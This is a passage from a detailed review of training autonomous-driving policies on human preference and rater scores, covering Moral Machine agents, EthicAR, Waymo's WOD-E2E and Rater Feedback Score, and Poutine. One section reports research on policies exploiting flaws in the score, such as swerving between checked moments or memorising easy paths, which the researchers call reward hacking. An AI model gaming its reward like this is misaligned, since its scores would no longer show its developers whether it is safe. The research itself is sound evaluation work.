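It is also hard to see why self-sacrifice would reduce the score, because the utilitarian label counts only pedestrians. If a vehicle drives into a wall to avoid three people on a crossing, its passengers may die, but the codebook marks the action as correct because the vehicle hits no pedestrians. Raters who admired self-sacrifice would push the policy towards the codebook's answer in such a scene. They would push it away from that answer only if the path that endangered the passengers also hit more pedestrians than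 another path, and the published results do not identify any such scenes.

Omission bias should make raters prefer staying on course to swerving either way, yet the policy did swerve right. Suppose the 40 test scenarios had the same mix of correct answers as the full set: 20 for swerving left, 12 for staying on course and 8 for swerving right. Since the policy never swerved left, all 17 of its correct answers would have come from the other 20 scenarios, an 85% match with the codebook. Staying on course could account for at most 12 of them, so the policy would have correctly swerved right in at least five of the eight scenarios that called for it. That looks more like a policy that minimises casualties but has a specific problem with swerving left than one that tends to avoid intervening. The actual mix in the test set is unpublished, so this is only suggestive.

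The raters may have disliked swerving left because they pictured oncoming traffic there, which would be sensible in a country that drives on the right. The cause could also be technical, such as an error in how the software labelled directions, or too few comparisons that included a left swerve. The researchers give inconsistent explanations. In their abstract, they describe the model as having learned the raters' preference faithfully, but in a figure caption they blame overfitting to "human preference noise", a term that would not fit a consistent preference for heroism.

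The raters' answers could help to settle this, but Mbrice and colleagues don't report them. They infer what the raters preferred mainly from what the policy did. They also don't report whether the reward model could predict comparisons it hadn't trained on, which Christiano and colleagues checked for their own reward predictors. Without that check, we don't know whether the reward model learned the raters' preferences. Removing the raters didn't help to separate the possibilities, because it also removed the reward model.

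Nobody asked the two raters to apply the utilitarian codebook, so even if they did reject casualty minimisation, that would not show they were biased. Their answers are errors only if the codebook is right, and Goodall's objections to harm minimisation are a reason to doubt that it always is.

### What a decisive repeat would need

The cheapest step would be to publish the existing comparisons and count how often the raters favoured each action. After that, three checks could separate the raters' morals from a fault in training:

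| Check | If the raters' morals are the cause | If training is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Count the raters' choices | They reject left swerves that would hit fewer people | They often approve of those swerves |
| Replace the raters with a program that always prefers fewer casualties | The policy learns to swerve left | The policy still avoids swerving left |
| Train several times from different random starting weights | The policy avoids the same action each time | The avoided action may change |

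The second check is the most useful because it keeps the reward model and changes only the source of the preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues used the same idea when they tested their learning method on computer-generated voters. They could not run that test on the real Moral Machine data because nobody knows which outcome the voters would have collectively chosen in a new dilemma.

The researchers could also mirror every scene left to right and collect new preferences. If the policy still refused to swerve left, the likely cause would be the software. If it now refused to swerve right, the cause would more likely be something in the scenes or in the raters' reactions to them.

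The test set would need around 385 scenarios to measure accuracy to within about five percentage points. Each of the three actions should be correct equally often, so that a policy that always chooses the same action scores only 33%.

Testing for self-sacrifice requires a codebook that also counts passengers. Some scenes could set one passenger against three pedestrians, and others three passengers against one pedestrian. A rater who wants to save the most lives would approve of sacrificing the passengers only in the first kind of scene, while a rater who admires self-sacrifice for its own sake might approve of it in both.

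A repeat would also need many more than two raters, from varied backgrounds. It would need to let them call two actions equally good and show them some scenes more than once. The published method should include what the raters see. Behzadan and colleagues, who developed TrolleyMod, criticised the Moral Machine for ignoring environmental nudges, which are details of a scene that can influence a choice. The position of the kerb or of oncoming traffic could be such a detail and might explain a dislike of one direction.

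As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published reply to the paper and no attempt to repeat the experiment.

### Other agents that learn from crash choices

The most similar study, *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* by Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, got almost the opposite result. It used answers from the Moral Machine to influence a reinforcement learning agent in a simple grid world. A trolley is heading for a group of people, and the agent can divert it towards a smaller group by reaching a switch.

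The agent combines two moral theories, each with a scoring rule the researchers wrote by hand. Under utilitarianism, the agent loses one point for every person hit. Under deontology, which judges actions by moral rules, it loses one point for using the switch and none for leaving it alone. Human answers determine only the weight of each theory. To set the weights, the researchers applied the Bradley–Terry model to Moral Machine dilemmas with groups of the same sizes and estimated how strongly people preferred to save the larger group.

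They tried two ways of combining the theories. Nash voting gives each theory a limited supply of votes to use on the actions that matter by its standards. Variance voting rescales each theory's preferences so that utilitarianism cannot dominate just because its numbers are larger.

With one person on the other track, the agent diverted the trolley when two or more people were in danger under Nash voting, and when three or more were in danger under variance voting. With two people on the other track, it did so only when four or more were in danger under Nash voting, and three or more under variance voting. So the agent usually intervened, whereas Mbrice and colleagues believe their raters taught the policy to avoid redirecting harm.

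The two results do not directly contradict each other. The Moral Machine's visitors strongly preferred to save more lives, and Thapa and colleagues designed their agent to turn that preference into a weight for utilitarianism. Their result shows that the preference remains after the conversion, but not that a network can learn crash ethics from raters without theories written in advance.

Other work is further from Goodall's proposal. *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 US patent application, describes a reinforcement learning agent that would learn from a dataset of human moral judgements about vehicle dilemmas, but a patent application is not evidence that the method works. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned language models on other preferences and used Moral Machine dilemmas only to test them. In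 early tests, the models often refused to answer the dilemmas.

### Policies with hand-written ethical costs

Researchers can avoid raters altogether by writing the ethical standard as a formula. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a policy called EthicAR to make progress along its route while keeping an ethical cost below a set limit. As in Goodall's formula, each road user's risk is probability multiplied by harm. The ethical cost then combines three principles:

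- The Bayes principle lowers the average risk.
- The equality principle reduces differences in risk between people.
- The maximin principle reduces the worst possible harm, however unlikely.

The principles come from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which also includes a fourth principle that gives less consideration to road users responsible for the risk.

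An example with invented figures shows how the principles can conflict. One path gives a cyclist a risk of 0.30 and a driver 0.10, while another gives each of them 0.22. The first path has the lower average risk, 0.20 against 0.22, but its two risks differ by 0.20, while those on the second path are equal. If the average and the difference count equally and the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the penalties are 0.40 and 0.22. The policy should therefore take the second path despite its higher total risk, and anyone who objects can see which weight to change.

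Li and Okhrin trained the policy in simulation on 1,300 scenes from real traffic and tested it on 75 others. They repeated the training with different random seeds. The table gives average risks for EthicAR at their strictest cost limit and for a simpler agent with no ethical cost:

| Training cost | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to everybody | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Risk to own vehicle only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
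| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The policy that counted everybody's risk gave the lowest risk to its own vehicle and to others. This may not hold in general, because at the loosest limit the policy that counted only its own vehicle's risk gave that vehicle a lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. The risks also varied widely between scenes.

The researchers judged the policy by the same risk estimates they trained it to reduce. The results are good evidence that it learned the formula, but they don't show whether people would approve of how it drives. The 90.3% result from Stony Brook has the same limitation, since that policy also learned from a reward that researchers specified.

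Hand-written costs do have an advantage in everyday driving, where nobody faces certain death and small differences in risk matter. In one test scene, EthicAR stayed behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the agents it was compared with tried to overtake and left the cyclist little room. Li and Okhrin consider waiting more ethical. They did not ask any raters, who would find a scene like this much easier to judge than a choice about whom to kill.

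## Scoring recorded driving at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has collected human scores for scenes of this kind. In *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), trained raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. This is the closest documented industry practice to Goodall's phase 2, because people judge possible actions after the event and developers can train a policy on the scores.

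Waymo presents the scores, which run from 0 for the worst driving to 10 for the best, as a measure of driving quality, not ethics. When Waymo (2025) launched a public competition based on the dataset, it asked entrants to "predict optimal driving behavior in challenging situations". Xu and colleagues do not say that Waymo trains its taxis on these scores.

### How Waymo finds and prepares a scene

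The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, recorded during automated and human driving. Waymo divided it into 2,037 segments for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. Raters scored just under 6,000 paths, all in the validation and test segments, and the test scores are secret.

Waymo's software searched driving logs for 11 types of rare scene, such as a cyclist losing control, a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position or a large box in the road. In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the original driving. The search rules used data on the surrounding people and vehicles, so they could find events that the Waymo vehicle barely reacted to. The SHRP 2 triggers would have missed many of these.

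The labelling then has three steps:

1. **Pick the critical moment.** Raters watch the whole video, decide what the vehicle should do, and find the earliest moment at which the camera images show the problem. Their instructions also tell them to choose a frame in which the vehicle has already begun to respond, and to write down their reason.
2. **Choose three candidate trajectories.** A motion-prediction model generates up to 64 five-second paths. Software sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually passes on fewer than 12. The rater picks three, including at least one that seems optimal or appropriate.
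3. **Score each path.** Raters see the camera images, a map and the three paths, and can move backwards and forwards through the recording.

Raters can therefore see what other road users did next, which can cause outcome bias. For example, a rater may deduct a point for unnecessary braking because the recording shows that a pedestrian on the kerb never stepped out.

The other road users also follow the recording and do not react to the candidate path. Replayed crash reconstructions have the same weakness, and here it gets worse over the five seconds of each path.

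Every scene had to include at least one good path. The best of the three paths always scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues describe as the minimum for a path to count as safe and feasible. This requirement excludes scenes like Goodall's bus on the bridge, where all three paths are likely to end in a crash, so Waymo's raters judge how to stay out of trouble only in scenes where that is possible.

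### Ten points, minus the faults

Each path starts with 10 points, and raters deduct points under five criteria:

| Criterion | What counts as a fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision, near miss or other unsafe condition | 2 |
| Legality | Breaking traffic law, including the rules around emergency vehicles | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking necessity | Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
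| Efficiency | Hesitation, needless lane changes or over-reaction to distant road users | 1 |

Deductions are cumulative. A path with only a safety fault scores 8, two points above the minimum of 6. A path that is both unsafe and illegal scores 6, which just meets the minimum, and one with all five faults scores 2. Raters may deduct more at their discretion when a path has several faults.

A path that ran over a pedestrian would presumably lose far more than 2 points, since it would almost certainly break the law as well. The published rules are precise about needless lane changes but don't set the size of this extra deduction, so scores in the most serious cases depend most on the individual rater.

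No criterion covers who bears the harm. A near miss with a child and a near miss with a parked van each count as one safety fault. If every path would injure somebody, the criteria give a rater no basis for choosing whether to endanger the passenger, the pedestrian or the person who caused the danger.

The deductions do contain some ethical choices. A path with one near miss gets 8 points, and so does a path on which the car brakes unnecessarily and then hesitates. The deductions thus weigh safety against convenience, much as the severities do in Goodall's formula. Waymo's designers chose these weights in advance, so it is impossible to tell from the raters' scores whether the raters would have chosen the same ones.

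### From three rated paths to a score for any path

A driving model's path will rarely match any of the three rated paths exactly. Waymo therefore uses a formula, the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), to judge it by its distance from them. Around each rated path is a trust region, within which the model's path gets the rater's full score. Outside the region, the score falls quickly:

score = s × 0.1^max(max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat) − 1, 0)

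Here s is the rater's score, Δ_long is how far the model's path is ahead of or behind the rated one, and Δ_lat is how far it is to the side. The two τ values are the distances allowed in each direction. If the rated path starts at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or faster, the allowed distances are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre to the side after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five seconds. They shrink at lower speeds, reaching half these values at walking pace.

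The calculation covers only two moments, three and five seconds into the path. At each, the model's path gets the highest of its scores against the three rated paths, and the RFS is the average of the two results. In the examples below, the model's path at three seconds is inside the trust region of a path rated 10, and it then drifts to one side. The other two rated paths are too far away to affect the score.

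| Distance to the side after 5 seconds | Multiple of the allowed distance | Score at 3 seconds | Score at 5 seconds | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 m | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2.25 m | 1.25 | 10 | 5.62 | 7.81 |
| 2.7 m | 1.5 | 10 | 3.16 | 6.58 |
| 3.6 m | 2 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |

In the third row, the score at five seconds is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.16, and the average of 10 and 3.16 is 6.58.

If the average is below 4, Waymo raises it to 4. Xu and colleagues show a scene in which all three rated paths turn left and the model turns right, so the model gets the floor score of 4. *NTR* (2026) describes the rule slightly differently, with the floor applied at each of the two moments, which would raise 3.16 to 4 and the RFS in the third row to 7.0.

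Because of the floor, a model that closely followed a path rated 1 would score 4, and so would a model that found a safe manoeuvre unlike any of the three rated paths. Training a policy on the RFS would therefore not favour the safe manoeuvre over the bad path.

The formula also ignores direction. A path 1.8 metres to the right of a perfect one gets the same 10 points as a path 1.8 metres to the left, even if there is a cyclist on the right. The raters would see the cyclist, but they can't lower the path's score because they never see the model's path.

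The RFS works only in scenes that people have already scored, so it is also not a reward model in the sense used so far.

### Poutine and its 479 labelled scenes

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the RFS as the reward for reinforcement learning. Poutine is a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a path from camera images. It first learned to copy human drivers, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's recordings of rare events. The researchers call this version Poutine-Base.

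They then trained Poutine on the 479 labelled validation scenes. For each scene, it proposed eight paths, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. Poutine therefore learned first from behaviour labels and then from judgement labels, although the judgements were about driving quality rather than ethics.

| What drove | RFS on validation scenes | RFS on hidden test scenes |
|---|---|---|
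| General-purpose model without the driving pre-training | 5.59 | Not given |
| Poutine-Base | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Poutine, after training on the RFS | Used for training | 7.99 |
| Recorded driver | 8.13 | Not given |

Poutine won Waymo's 2025 competition, and Xu and colleagues give its score more precisely as 7.986. The raters' scores contributed little to the win, because Poutine-Base would have won without them. They added 0.08, equivalent to avoiding one 2-point deduction in every 25 scenes. Xu and colleagues saw similar gains when they gave their own, weaker model images from more cameras or let it make several attempts.

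A perfect copy of the driving in the logs would score 8.13 out of 10, so raters often thought a better path was available or found fault with the one taken. This supports Goodall's view that what drivers do differs from what people approve of, even in scenes that ended without a dilemma.

Xu and colleagues compare Poutine with AutoVLA, a similar model that was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path. AutoVLA scored 7.556 and gained less from reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the final test. But the two models also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. A model trained on the RFS also has an advantage when models are ranked by RFS.

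Scores have continued to rise. Waymo's *Challenges* page lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboard remains open. In October 2026, *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135 on the hidden test, the highest score among published methods. The recorded driver scored 8.13, but on the validation scenes, so the near match does not show that the model drives as well as a person.

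### Better judgement or a better fit to the score?

A policy could raise its RFS by learning what raters value or by exploiting flaws in the formula. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two such flaws. The formula checks only two moments, so a path could swerve at four seconds and return by five without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a policy can memorise the easiest highly rated path in each training scene.

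Lu and colleagues, most of whom work at or with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, changed the training reward to close both gaps. They checked the path at every second from one to five, and combined all three rated paths instead of taking the best match. They still used the standard RFS for testing. On 100 scenes held out of training, their policy's best score was 8.211 with the new reward, compared with 7.990 with the original. Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the paths, since checking more moments did not help on its own.

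Their results also show that much of a gain can be specific to the training scenes. The score rose by 1.26 points over all 438 scenes, 338 of which the policy had trained on, but by only 0.52 on the 100 held-out scenes. Even 0.52 may overstate the gain, because the researchers used the same 100 scenes to choose which version of the policy to report. In one less successful variant, the score kept rising on the training scenes while falling on the held-out ones. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, though ordinary overfitting would produce the same pattern.

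In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the score against a different human judgement. They selected 151 of Waymo's validation scenes, showed annotators a model's path beside the recorded driver's, and asked whether the model's path introduced any additional threat. Their list of 32 threats, based on California's driver handbook, ranges from collision risks to poor-quality driving.

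The original Poutine was not publicly available, so Sun and colleagues built their own version, which had an RFS of 7.89. It introduced at least one threat in 65% of scenes. Among the paths with the highest RFS, 40% still introduced at least one threat. Another planner, with a higher RFS of 8.06, introduced at least one in 53% of scenes.

These percentages are not as bad as they sound, because the most common problem was poor-quality driving, and threats in the collision category affected 17% of the rebuilt Poutine's paths. The method also uses the recorded driver as the standard, although Waymo's raters often preferred another path. The rebuilt model performed like Poutine-Base, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the RFS made Poutine more or less safe. It does show that a high RFS is weak evidence that a particular path is safe.

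Waymo's researchers defend the score in the supplement to the conference version of *WOD-E2E* (2026). They simulated the rated paths with other road users who could react, and measured collisions, progress and departures from the road. The path that raters liked best was also the best by these measures 82% of the time, compared with only 51% for the path closest to the recorded driver's.

This is good evidence that the raters' judgements were sensible and that replaying fixed traffic did not badly mislead them. But the simulation tested the paths that raters had scored. Poutine's paths usually fall between or beside those, so their scores come from the distance formula. Waymo's results are therefore compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, because the formula can give a fourth path the wrong score even when raters have judged the other three correctly.

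None of these tests concerns ethics. Waymo's raters never scored a choice about how to divide an unavoidable risk between two people, so a policy could match their scores perfectly and still have learned nothing about how to make that choice.

### No published agreement between Waymo's raters

Xu and colleagues report no figure for inter-rater agreement in the paper or its supplement. They also do not say how many people scored each path or whether anyone scored the same path twice. Training the raters and asking for written reasons should make the scores more consistent, but nobody outside Waymo can tell by how much.

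Waymo would need to measure how well raters agree at each step. Two raters might deduct points the same way but choose different critical moments, or pick different paths from the dozen offered. Either difference would change the RFS of every model tested on that scene.

Other driving researchers have published such figures:

| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *CoLT-Drive* (2026) | Which actions are acceptable near an obstacle | Three annotators chose identical sets in 78.5% of 1,768 samples |
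| Sun and colleagues | Whether a path adds a threat | Three researchers overlapped on 79.3%, with a kappa of 0.71 |
| *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025) | Activations of automatic emergency brakes | Three labellers gave identical ratings in over two-thirds of cases |

The tasks differ too much to rank by agreement, but comparing them suggests what affects it. In *CoLT-Drive*, annotators agreed less about road hazards, where staying in the lane cautiously, steering around the hazard and stopping could all be reasonable. The emergency-brake labellers saw only a replay from above, without camera images, and the researchers think this limited their agreement. Waymo's raters had both a map and camera images.

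Training also matters. Labels that Sun and colleagues collected from two people outside the project were less consistent. These annotators struggled to tell from a path drawn on a photograph how the car would move. A developer who recruits the public to score crashes, as a democratic version of Goodall's plan might require, would face the same difficulty.

### Letting software score the alternatives

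Waymo's method requires people to score every scene, and several groups have tried to automate that work. Rao and colleagues add scored alternatives to recorded driving. They bend the recorded path in thousands of ways and simulate each version against the logged traffic. Across 95,998 scenes, this produced 2.61 million paths that passed their checks, several hundred times as many as Waymo's raters scored.

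Their evaluator treats safety very differently from Waymo's rules:

score = no collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each item is between 0 and 1. A path with full marks except for 0.8 on progress scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If the vehicle causes a collision and gets 0 for the first item, the whole score is 0. Waymo's rules deduct 2 points out of 10 for the same fault, unless the rater deducts more. The automatic rule is stricter, but it counts only collisions that are the vehicle's fault, and it does not distinguish between the people who might be hurt. Waymo's raters can also approve of leaving the road to avoid a crash, but the automatic rule has no such exception.

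Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, keep people's labels but automatically compare a model's path with several reference paths. Some of the references are crashes, so a path that resembles a crash can score lower than one that is merely too fast, which avoids part of the problem with Waymo's floor. In a test on simulated drives, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the whole drive went. That is a stronger correlation than the −0.45 for distance from one expert path, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

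Vision-language models can also act as judges, but not reliably without training. Sun and colleagues asked a small version of ChatGPT whether paths added a threat. It was right 50% of the time and found only 8% of the threats. A much smaller model they trained on their annotators' labels was right 83% of the time on a small test set. Such a model learns from the raters it replaces, so any bias they share is likely to pass into its scores.

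Some researchers clean up the human labels first. *DriveJudge* (2026), which presents an evaluator based on a vision-language model, removed pairs of paths from an earlier dataset when people had no clear reason to prefer either. Most of these pairs differed only in trivial ways, such as creeping forward or standing still, so removing them lost little information. The same filter would be riskier in a crash dataset, as with the incomparable pairs that Christiano and colleagues left out.

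Motional, another company that develops automated vehicles, has published labelling rules of its own with the University of California, Los Angeles. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe 20,000 clips in which Google's Gemini model compares the driver's action with plausible alternatives. It labels each alternative in one of three ways:

- Safe, if the action is feasible and raises no safety or legal concern.
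- Suboptimal, if it needlessly reduces safety margins, comfort, efficiency or progress.
- Unsafe, if it creates a concrete risk of a collision, a traffic violation or leaving the drivable area.

One expert checks the labels and another audits the result. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with 76.1% of the model's judgements about alternatives. They saw the model's label first, so this figure probably overstates how often they would have reached the same answer independently. Like Waymo's criteria, the three labels leave out who would be harmed. The experts excluded any case whose ambiguity they could not resolve.
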